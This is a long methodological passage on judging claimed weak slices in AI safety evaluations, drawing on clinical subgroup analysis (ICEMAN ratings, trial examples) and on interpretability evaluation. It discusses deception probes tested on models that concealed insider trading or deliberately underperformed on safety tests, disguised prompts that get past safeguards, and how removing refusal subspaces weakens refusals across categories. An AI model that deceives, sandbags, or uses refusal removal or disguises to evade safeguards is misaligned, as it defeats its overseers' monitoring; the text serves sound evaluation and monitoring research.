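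Safety evaluators have particular reason to run this check. Translation software probably makes the most errors on slang, code words and elaborate disguises, which may also be what gets past a model's safeguards. If 30 of L's 100 prompts fail the translation check, the remaining 70 could be the easy ones, and the model would look safer in L than it is. Running the English versions of those 70 would show whether they are easier than the full set.

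### When the slice stands in for something else

A language label can also stand in for unrecorded attributes, such as who wrote the prompts. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* ("disaggregated" means split by subgroup). They study models that predict an outcome, such as a disease, from a person's characteristics, and draw causal diagrams of how the groups might differ.

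One of the simplest diagrams shows what statisticians call covariate shift. An arrow runs from a person's characteristics to the outcome. A two-headed arrow links the characteristics to the person's group, because some unmeasured factor makes certain characteristics more common in one group. No arrow links the group directly to the outcome, so knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the outcome once you know their characteristics.

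Unequal scores need not indicate a defect, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Patients with a clear test result have a 5% chance of disease, and patients with a borderline result have a 60% chance, whatever their group. For both groups, the most accurate model that uses only this test predicts no disease for clear results and disease for borderline ones, so it is right for 95% of clear results and 60% of borderline ones. Its accuracy is 88% in a group where 80% of results are clear and 74% in a group where 40% are clear.

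Equal scores don't show fairness either. A model with 74% accuracy in both groups would pass a test for equal performance, but it would give the first group worse predictions than the data allow, without helping the second.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing the ordinary results by group alongside a controlled comparison. This comparison reweights the whole population to match each group's mix, much as in the example of the disguised prompts. Evaluators should choose what to control for based on how the data arose, and state those causal assumptions. In Californian census data, differences between racial and ethnic groups in how well a model predicted income largely disappeared after controlling for people's other characteristics, but the differences in predicting public health insurance generally did not.

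A gap that a controlled comparison explains may still be a defect in the model. As they warn, the comparison can't distinguish errors that no model could avoid from errors due to a poor model. In the disease example, 74% is the best any model can do. But a model could refuse every disguised harmful request, so a 13% failure rate on them is a defect in every language. The comparison does show that the developer should fix it by training the model on disguised requests instead of collecting more safety data in L. If speakers of L send more disguised requests, the 9% is also the right estimate of how often the model will fail for those speakers.

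Selection bias is harder to deal with, because neither the ordinary results nor the controlled comparison can be trusted without assumptions about how cases entered the data. If selection depends only on the characteristics or only on the group, the best model for the selected data is still right for everyone. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the results can be biased differently in each group. In one of their simulations, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. If half of each group truly had the outcome, the data would show rates of 38% and 24%, and no one could detect the error from the data alone. The same problem arises when reviewers mostly read conversations that users complain about, and the rate of complaints varies by language.

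### What randomisation protects

In a clinical trial, random assignment makes treated and untreated women alike on average, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of a drug's effect in women. But patients' sex isn't randomly assigned, so randomization doesn't establish why the drug's effect differs between women and men. If the women in the trial are older than the men, age may explain the difference.

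Comparing two models on the same prompts in L is less prone to confounding than comparing the two arms of a trial, because the prompts are identical, while the arms are alike only on average. An evaluator can trust the comparison between models as long as the grader treats both models' answers equally. But prompts are not randomly assigned to languages, so any of the rival explanations above could account for a gap between L and English.

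An evaluator can put the same request to the model in both languages, whereas a trialist cannot rerun a patient as the other sex. If every request is first written in English, however, all the translation errors will be in the L versions. To balance them, speakers of L could write half of the requests and English speakers the other half, with each half translated into the other language. A gap that appears in both halves is hard to attribute to translation.

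## Slices in interpretability evaluations

So far, this report has covered what models write. An interpretability evaluation tests whether a claim about a model's internal calculations is true. Developers increasingly want to use such claims for monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work, partly because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

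As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. Most claims are about one of these objects:

| Object | What it is | Typical claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | A single unit in a layer, whose output is one number | It responds to song titles |
| Direction | A weighted combination of activations (several directions together form a subspace) | Removing it stops the model refusing requests |
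| Feature | A direction that a second program, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned to extract | It is active when the model flatters a user |
| Probe | A small classifier that researchers train on activations | It detects deception |
| Circuit | A set of connected components | It produces a particular behaviour |

An explanation either describes one of these in words or is a simpler model that imitates the original. Any of these kinds of claim can be true on average but false in a slice.

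### One threshold, different error rates

A deception probe gives each answer a score, and the evaluator chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive. Evaluators often choose the threshold that flags 1% of honest answers. But scores can be higher or lower in a slice for reasons unrelated to deception, such as the language or style of the text.

Suppose honest answers have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive answers score 4 points higher on average in every slice. All scores are 1 point higher in fiction and 1 point lower in language L. A threshold of about 2.46 then flags 1% of honest answers overall.

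| Slice | Share of answers | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 90% | 0.7% | 94% |
| Fiction | 5% | 7.3% | 99% |
| Language L | 5% | 0.03% | 71% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 93% |

The probe flags honest fiction ten times as often as honest chat, and it misses 29% of deceptive answers in L. The usual summary of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. Here the AUROC is 0.998 within every slice, so it would not reveal either problem.

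The evaluator could set a separate threshold for L, but with 300 honest answers in L, only about three would score above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, too few to estimate that threshold well. Subtracting each slice's average honest score and then using one threshold for all slices needs less data. With 100 honest answers, that average has a standard error of 0.1, and an error of that size would change a false positive rate of 1% to about 0.8% or 1.3%. This method works only if scores in L have the same spread as elsewhere.

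Neither remedy helps with different types of deception, because a monitor's operator doesn't know in advance which type will occur. The evaluator can only report how often the probe catches each type at the common threshold. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes on scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

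Those are good results for the types tested, but the 1% false positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about share trading may score much higher than an honest answer about cooking, as honest fiction does in the example. Before using the probe on a trading assistant, an evaluator should measure the probe's false positive rate on honest answers about trading.

### Explanations that fit only the strongest activations

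A single neuron can also be used as a detector if someone knows what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers traditionally find out what activates a neuron by running many texts through the model, reading the ones that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

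*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that interpreting a neuron from the sentences that activate it most can mislead. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, suggested a single simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset had nothing to do with that concept. The paper found the same "interpretability illusion" in combinations of neurons. One of its datasets held 58,645 sentences, so a researcher who read the top 20 would see about 0.03% of it.

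In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the opposite view. His preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that activates positively for ships and negatively for tax law counts as two clean poles, even though the two topics are unrelated. Counting this way is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on later layers, but it means the 90% is a share of poles, not neurons. If whether one pole is clean were independent of whether the other is, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

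The figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron activates most strongly on texts about the Titanic, and more weakly on texts about voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. It is a matter of judgement whether that neuron has one job. An auditor who looks for a link between such texts will usually find one, just as doctors can usually explain a chance difference between subgroups. A description is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's activations on new texts.

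The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this on another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easy. If the description is "Colorado", most random passages are obviously irrelevant. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, as would passages that mention Colorado without activating the neuron.

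Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because the model depends on them most. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9% on average over all the test text. But if 1% of that text were in L and started with the same loss as the rest, its loss could double while the loss elsewhere rose by 1.9%, and the overall rise would still be 2.9%. Weak activations could matter a great deal in a rare language or an unusual situation. Reporting the rise in loss separately for each slice would show whether they do.

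The result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The Qwen model had needed 7.8% of the available neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

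In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in texts about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is a share of cases, not of neurons or poles, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

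Some researchers remain unconvinced. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that one aim of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may not fit those situations.

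An evaluator relying on a neuron's description should test it on texts with strong, moderate, weak and no activation, and separately on the slices where the neuron will be used. Activation strength isn't fixed before the model runs, so it isn't a valid slice for comparing two models, but it can still show where a neuron's description stops working within one model.

### Do different refusals have different directions?

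Researchers have often captured a model's tendency to refuse requests with a single direction. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested whether different kinds of refusal can be changed independently:

1. They collected 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy. They used 60 of each for fitting and 20 for the final test.
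2. They gave the model each request with an instruction to comply and again with an instruction to refuse if policy required it, and recorded the difference in activations.
3. For each category, they found the two directions along which these differences varied most. Those two directions form the category's subspace.
4. They removed one subspace at a time and measured how much the model's preference for "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed in every category.

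They also removed the directions most closely tied to the general decision to refuse, then measured how much the remaining subspaces overlap on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of removing a subspace on its own category | 4.06 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
| Average effect on the other categories | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Effect of removing a random subspace | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
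| Overlap between different categories | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Overlap when refitting the same category on resampled requests | 0.686 | 0.402 | 0.331 |

Removing a category's subspace affected the other categories almost as much, and only about 4% to 9% of the effect was specific to the category. A researcher who looked only at the first row would miss this and might conclude that each category has its own mechanism. The relevant comparison is with the other categories, just as a drug's effect in women is compared with its effect in everyone else. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers will find it difficult to modify one kind of refusal without changing the others.

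In a second dataset, with eight categories of harmful request, removing Gemma's subspace for sexual content reduced its preference for refusing such requests by 4.23 and its preference for refusing requests about cybercrime by 3.76. A developer who did this to make the model less likely to refuse sexual requests would also make it more willing to help with cybercrime. Removing the cybercrime subspace reduced the preference for refusing sexual requests by only 1.56.

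The checks on stability are less convincing. Sharma and colleagues describe the subspaces as highly reproducible because the overlaps in the last row are roughly 700 to 1,500 times what chance would produce. But two random subspaces in a space of some 4,000 dimensions hardly overlap, so even a large multiple of chance is very weak evidence of reproducibility. In Llama and Mistral, a category's subspace resembles its own refitted version about as much as another category's subspace. The comparison is rough, because the last row comes from one layer and the row above it averages twelve, but it suggests that the method identifies something common to many refusals more reliably than anything specific to one category.

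Random subspaces can't test for this. A better control would shuffle the category labels among the requests and fit five new subspaces. If the results looked much the same, the categories would have added little.

Circuits are also difficult to evaluate because different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A or only B gives the right output, so both circuits get a perfect score even though neither describes the whole system. Forcing A to 0 while B runs normally would still give the right output, which would show that A is not the only route.

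Comparing circuits across slices can suggest differences that don't exist. If one team found circuit A on English prompts and another found circuit B on prompts in language L, they could easily conclude that the model works differently in the two languages, even if both circuits operate in both. Researchers can also miss a real difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace circuits directly through neurons, but even a circuit that matches the model on 95% of prompts could fail on every prompt in L if L makes up 5% of the test set.

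### Ten thousand features and twenty slices

An evaluator who tests 10,000 features against 20 slices makes 200,000 comparisons. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 10,000 significant results. Trying several layers, or several versions of the autoencoder, multiplies the number of comparisons.

A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/200,000, or one in four million. This reduces power less than it does for failure rates, because every prompt provides information about activations, while failures are rare. With 100 prompts in L and 1,900 elsewhere, a feature's average activation would have to differ between the two groups by about 0.53 standard deviations to be significant, compared with 0.20 for a single test. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would be less strict.

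But many features would pass even the strictest correction because L is a different language. To explain why the model fails in L, a feature has to distinguish the 9 failures from the 91 safe answers, and with so few failures, some features are likely to do so by chance. Suppose every feature is active on a random 10% of prompts. About nine of the 10,000 would then be active on at least five of the 9 failures. If one of them had a description such as "religious language" or "polite requests", a researcher could easily build a theory around it.

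Held-out data is the best protection here, as it is for slices found by searching. If the evaluator collects another 9 failures in L, the probability that a feature chosen by chance is active on five or more of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested many regions of the brain without correcting for their number, found small regions that seemed to respond. The star signs in ISIS-2 served a similar purpose, since in both cases researchers ran an ordinary analysis where they knew there was nothing to find.

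*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests interpretability methods on a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, a search without correction for multiple comparisons found combinations of activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove those results. But a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no such correction would remove that result.

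The explanation is that even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The paper therefore compares the trained model with many random copies instead of with guessing:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper used 100 and tested three kinds of probe:

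- **Sentiment.** Probes on trained BERT beat guessing in every layer, but in no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks. The gap did grow in later layers, so this doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places.** In the small model Pythia-160m, the initial codes for words already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved on the random ones and were clearly better by the end.

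Whether a probe's reliance on individual words matters depends on what the probe is claimed to do. A sentiment monitor may be useful even if it detects sentiment only from individual words, though a simple word-counting program might do as well. The problem is more serious for deception, because a probe that detects only words associated with lying will miss deceptive answers written in ordinary language. If the test set contains few such answers, nobody will notice that the probe misses them.

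Evaluators can choose among several controls, each suited to a different rival explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Random weights throughout the network | The words already contain the information, and any network would preserve it |
| Random layers with the trained codes for words | The layers add nothing to those codes |
| Random rotation of the activations | Any direction would work as well as this neuron |
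| A partly trained version of the model | The model had the property before the training that supposedly produced it |
| Shuffled labels | The method is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Held-out data | The finding applies only to the prompts the researcher searched |

Random networks could also provide a control group within every slice, which most AI evaluations lack. Suppose a deception probe is 90% accurate in English and 80% accurate in L, while probes on random networks are 75% and 65% accurate. Training the network added 15 points in both languages, so the 10-point gap would more likely come from the texts or their labels than from how the model represents deception in L. If probes on the random networks were 75% accurate in both languages, the model's training would be the more likely cause. Comparing the gains from training across languages is an interaction test, with the random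 networks corresponding to the untreated patients.

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which inputs and interventions the explanation covers, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is and which controls they ran. If several explanations fit equally well, as A and B do, researchers would report all of them. None of this requires retraining the model. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

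These rules would prevent many false discoveries, but a researcher could follow them and still miss a weak slice, because the error is an average over the inputs the researcher chose. An evaluator should also report the error for each slice.

### Explanations that fit some people worse

A bank that uses a complex model to decide who gets a loan may explain the decisions with a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model's fidelity is how closely it matches the complex one. Suppose it agrees with 97% of decisions for a majority that makes up 90% of applicants, and with 77% for the remaining minority. Its overall fidelity is 95%, but almost a quarter of the minority would get explanations from a model that would have decided their case differently. This can happen even if the complex model is equally accurate for both groups.

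In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested four popular explanation methods on real data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, and found that fidelity differed significantly between groups. They narrowed the gaps in some settings, but not all, with training methods designed to protect the worst-off group, so they recommend telling users about any gaps that remain.

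Descriptions of neurons could have the same weakness across languages. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function depends partly on whether the auditor treats closely related idioms in two languages as the same. If a tool writes its descriptions from mostly English text, high average accuracy is only weak evidence that they are accurate in another language. An evaluator can easily check this by having a judge model predict each neuron's activations from its description on passages in that language, then comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy in English.

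## Rating the credibility of a claimed weak slice

The evidence about a slice is often still mixed after all these checks. For example, the gap in language L is significant on its own but not after correcting for twenty slices, nobody predicted it, and nobody has checked the grader in L. Doctors who read clinical trials have the same difficulty and have developed rating instruments for it. The rater answers fixed questions about a claim and combines the answers into one judgement of how likely the claim is to be true.

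### From checklists to ICEMAN

In 1991, Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues published advice on judging subgroup results, and Oxman and Guyatt published *A consumer's guide to subgroup analyses* in 1992. By 2002, a widely used list had seven criteria. In 2009, Guyatt's group (Sun, Briel and colleagues) added four more in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a plan for a review of trials. Most of the eleven remain in some form in ICEMAN, the instrument Guyatt and others published in 2020.

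| Criterion in the 2009 list | Place in ICEMAN's version for single trials |
| --- | --- |
| The attribute was fixed at randomisation (new in 2009) | Checked before the rating starts |
| The comparison is within studies, not between them | Only in the version for meta-analyses |
| An interaction test makes chance unlikely | Question 3 |
| The effect is independent of other subgroup effects (new) | Optional |
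| Investigators stated the hypothesis in advance | Question 1 |
| They predicted the right direction (new) | Question 1 |
| They tested only a few hypotheses | Question 4 |
| The difference is large | Left out |
| Other studies agree | Question 2 |
| Related outcomes in the same study agree (new) | Optional |
| Indirect evidence supports it | Question 2 |

Schandelmaier and colleagues counted 30 earlier sets of criteria, with between 3 and 21 items each. None came from a rigorous development process or was tested on users before publication. Some items were vague, so readers had to decide, for example, whether seven hypotheses were "a small number".

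The team began by searching the literature and found 36 criteria in 150 publications (Schandelmaier, Chang and colleagues, 2019, *A systematic survey identified 36 criteria for assessing effect modification claims*). The six core members and nine outside experts then rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 7 and met as a panel to discuss them. The panel kept 20 criteria, made 8 optional and dropped 8, and some of the 20 were later merged. Finally, 17 people who write or edit medical research each applied a draft of the instrument to a published claim and described their difficulties in an interview. The team revised the instrument three times over the course of these interviews.

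### The five questions

Each question has four possible answers, two that lower credibility and two that raise it.

| Question | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers, or unclear | Probably raises | Definitely raises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Did the investigators predict the direction correctly? | Found afterwards, opposite to the prediction, or biologically very implausible | Vague prediction or no direction | Clear statement that they did, but no protocol | Correct prediction in an earlier protocol |
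| 2. Does earlier evidence support it? | Points the other way | None, weak or unclear | Limited or indirect | Strong and directly applicable |
| 3. What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01, up to 0.05, or no test | Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| 4. Did they test few attributes, or allow for the number? | Exploratory, or more than about 10 with no allowance | 4 to 10 with no allowance, or number not given | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer in a protocol, or number allowed for |
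| 5. For a continuous attribute such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Cut point chosen to fit the results | Cut point of unclear origin | Cut point set in advance | Whole range analysed |

The manual by Schandelmaier and colleagues illustrates each answer with a real trial. For question 4, investigators in a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries tested more than 20 patient characteristics and concluded that surgery helped less in patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial that randomized the aspirin dose found the opposite. For question 5, investigators in a breast cancer trial searched for the cut point on a genetic score that gave the largest difference between patients. Even with that cut point, the interaction p-value was 0.17.

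An optional question covers anything else that matters, such as a steady trend across several age groups. The rater then marks a point on a line divided into four bands.

| Band | Rough probability that the difference is real | Advice to doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Below 25% | Use the overall result for every subgroup |
| Low | 25% to 50% | The same, but note the remaining uncertainty |
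| Moderate | 51% to 75% | Use separate results, but note the remaining uncertainty |
| High | Above 75% | Use separate results |

The rating depends mainly on the worst answers. If every answer lowers credibility, the rating is very low. Two answers of "definitely lowers" usually limit it to low, while one such answer, or two of "probably lowers", usually limits it to moderate. If no answer lowers credibility, the rating will very likely be high. Raters can depart from these suggestions if they explain why.

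Missing information counts against a claim, because "unclear" is in the same column as "probably lowers". Schandelmaier and colleagues chose this deliberately, because few subgroup analyses find a difference and attempts to replicate the differences found have rarely succeeded.

### Tranexamic acid

The manual includes a completed form for one of the statistically strongest subgroup claims in medicine. The CRASH-2 trial gave injured patients either tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, or a placebo. Among patients who received the drug within an hour of injury, the risk of dying from bleeding was 32% lower than on placebo. It was 21% lower among those treated between one and three hours after injury, but 44% higher among those treated after three hours. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001.

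Schandelmaier and colleagues nevertheless rate the claim's credibility as only moderate. The p-value gets the best answer. The handling of time does too, because an analysis of the full range of times agreed with the one that used three groups. The investigators said they had correctly predicted the direction, but their protocol did not record the prediction, and they cited no earlier trial that showed the same pattern. Question 4 gets the worst answer because the investigators had planned four subgroup comparisons for other outcomes and called this analysis exploratory.

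The last answer seems too harsh. Even if the investigators had made 100 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would leave the p-value below 0.01, and the form includes a comment that multiple testing is unlikely to affect the conclusion. One answer of "definitely lowers" usually prevents a high rating, but that matters little in practice here, because a doctor should use the separate results at either rating, and giving the drug late may do harm.

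### 101 claims from cancer trials

Few subgroup claims have strong evidence. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials with subgroup analyses, covering 331,653 patients. The trials evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, with a median of 9 per trial and a maximum of 58. Only 65 trials (17%) reported interaction tests, and only one corrected for the number of comparisons.

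The investigators in 55 of the trials claimed a total of 101 differences between subgroups. More than half of these 55 trials reported no interaction test. Sherry and colleagues rated the claims with ICEMAN:

| Rating | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Very low | 25 |
| Low | 69 |
| Moderate | 7 |
| High | 0 |

Only 5 of the 101 claims had an interaction p-value of 0.01 or less. For 78, the investigators had tested more than ten attributes without accounting for how many they tested, or had labelled the analysis exploratory. They had correctly predicted the direction of the interaction for at most 7. The claims did better on earlier evidence, which gave at least some support to 49 of them.

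Trials that missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup analyses on average than successful ones, and their reports were more likely to claim a difference between subgroups without an interaction test. A developer whose safeguard shows no overall benefit will be similarly tempted to look for a language in which it worked. Sherry and colleagues give the example of ARTIST, a trial in which adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy after stomach cancer surgery made no difference overall but seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial in those patients found no difference.

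None of the 101 claims received a high rating, but if ICEMAN's probabilities are right, between 21 and 46 of them are true. A true claim can rate low because the investigators planned badly or reported too little. A single reviewer evaluated all the claims, so the exact split between low and very low is uncertain.

### Whether the ratings can be trusted

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for p-values and numbers of comparisons are arbitrary. The panel disagreed particularly about the p-value thresholds and compromised on 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. Using three thresholds instead of one makes the arbitrariness matter less, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 changes one answer by one step and may not affect the final rating.

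When the instrument was published, nobody had tested whether different raters give the same claim the same rating, or whether highly rated claims are more likely to replicate. Schandelmaier and colleagues planned to study the first question but doubted there would ever be enough replications for the second. The five failed replications described earlier are too few. The University of Basel's project page, *Instrument to assess the Credibility of effect Modification ANalyses (ICEMAN)*, still lists only one publication, the 2020 paper, although the grant was for both developing and validating the instrument.

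The nearest evidence compares instruments instead of raters. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) applied ICEMAN and two other checklists to five claims from one drug trial. The investigators had stated all five without softening words such as "may". None had a significant interaction test, and all three instruments gave them very poor ratings. This agreement is reassuring but not very informative, because the claims were so weak.

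A sixth difference, which the investigators had not claimed, was harder to rate. The drug seemed to improve walking distance only in patients with high resistance in the blood vessels of the lungs (p = 0.0009). Martínez-Puig and colleagues judged this moderately credible, while one of the other checklists rated its practical use "doubtful". Their ICEMAN form shows how much room there is for disagreement:

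- They answered "definitely lowers" for the number of comparisons. The trial had planned seven, which falls under "probably lowers" in the manual. The result also survived a correction, which could justify "definitely raises".
- Three other answers were "probably lowers", so four of the five counted against the claim. They still gave it the highest rating that one "definitely lowers" usually allows. ICEMAN's rules set upper limits but don't specify how to add up several weaknesses, so another rater could reasonably have chosen low.

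Evaluators can measure this disagreement by having two people rate the same claims independently, then calculating Cohen's kappa, which shows how far the raters' agreement exceeds what chance would produce. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* used kappa this way for its reviewers' ratings of subgroup claims.

ICEMAN also applies only to claims that a difference exists. This is easy to miss because its label for a very low rating is "very likely no effect modification". *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a 2023 review, compared how well a new kind of net worked in rural and mixed areas. The rate ratio was 0.79 (interval 0.66 to 0.95) in rural areas and 0.83 (0.67 to 1.03) in mixed ones. The claim of a difference received a very low rating, but the reviewers noted that ICEMAN is not meant to rule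 out a difference. Intervals this wide are compatible with a sizeable one. An evaluator who rated the claim "L is weak" as very low and then reported that L was sound would give false reassurance.

### A scoring system for treatment guidelines

A newer method combines credibility with importance. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?*, developed it for the Japanese Lung Cancer Society, which has to decide whether a subgroup result should change its recommendations. A result must first meet three conditions:

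- The trial's main result showed a meaningful benefit.
- The attribute was fixed before randomisation.
- The interaction p-value is below 0.15.

The result then gets up to three points for credibility, one each for design, analysis and context. Each area has two questions, and one "yes" is enough for the point. Clinical importance can add up to three more points. The guideline should use a result that scores four or more in total, while a result that scores two or three is only for reference.

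The threshold of 0.15 is much more lenient than ICEMAN's, under which any p-value above 0.05 gets the worst answer. This is reasonable, because Ninomiya and colleagues use it only to decide which results to examine further, and interaction tests often miss real differences. Their scoring of those results is less convincing. In one of their examples, a trial of the drug atezolizumab after lung cancer surgery, the drug seemed to reduce deaths much more in patients whose tumours had high levels of the protein PD-L1 (p = 0.041). A trial of a similar drug had found the opposite pattern for cancer recurrence. The claim still got its point for context, because laboratory research offered an explanation, and its credibility was rated "very high". Under ICEMAN, the conflicting trial and the p-value would probably limit it to moderate.

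Adding importance to credibility also makes the total ambiguous. A poorly supported claim with serious consequences and a well-supported claim with no serious consequences can both score three. ICEMAN leaves importance out, and AI evaluators should do the same. A possible weakness on bioweapons prompts is a good reason to run more tests, but its seriousness doesn't make it more likely to be real.

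The first condition, a significant overall effect, would be a mistake in AI evaluations. In medicine, it stops investigators from using a chance subgroup result to claim success for a failed trial. It was also among the 36 candidate criteria that Cochrane (2018) listed, though it is not one of ICEMAN's questions. But Gringras's map-reduce scaffold had almost no average effect on sycophancy because it made one model much worse and another much better, so this condition would have excluded one of the best-supported interactions in AI safety.

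### An adapted form for AI evaluations

Researchers have used ICEMAN outside randomised trials. *Interrelationship Between Baseline HbA1c, SGLT‐2 Inhibitor Use and Risk of Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a 2026 review, examined whether the risk of a dangerous complication from certain diabetes drugs depends on the patient's blood sugar. It rated the claim's credibility as moderate in observational studies but low in randomised trials, where the statistical evidence did not support it. The higher rating for observational studies is odd because they are more prone to confounding. ICEMAN's core questions for trials don't cover confounding, so a version for comparing slices needs a question about it.

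The form below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. Questions 1 to 5 adapt ICEMAN's, and questions 6 and 7 are new.

| Question | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers, or unclear | Probably raises | Definitely raises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Did the evaluator predict this weakness? | Found by searching, or contrary to the prediction | Slice listed without a direction | Prediction stated, but no dated plan | Prediction and reason in a plan dated before the run |
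| 2. Does earlier evidence agree? | Points the other way | None | Similar gap in a related slice or an older model | Significant gap in a separate evaluation of the same model |
| 3. What is the p-value for the difference, allowing for shared templates? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01, up to 0.05, or no direct test | Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| 4. Does the result survive the number of comparisons? | More than 10, and it fails a correction or nobody made one | The same with 4 to 10, or number unknown | 3 or fewer, but no dated plan | 3 or fewer in a dated plan, or it survives a full correction |
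| 5. Did the evaluator set the slice's boundaries without seeing the failures? | Set to enlarge the gap | Unclear | Written rule set beforehand | No judgement needed, or whole range analysed |
| 6. Are the grader and prompts comparable across slices? | They differ enough to explain the gap | Not checked in this slice | Human labels on a sample show similar errors | The gap remains with human labels and matched prompts |
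| 7. Does the gap recur on fresh data? | An adequate retest did not find it | No retest, or an inconclusive one | Yes, in a held-out part of the same data | Yes, on new prompts, at a threshold set beforehand |

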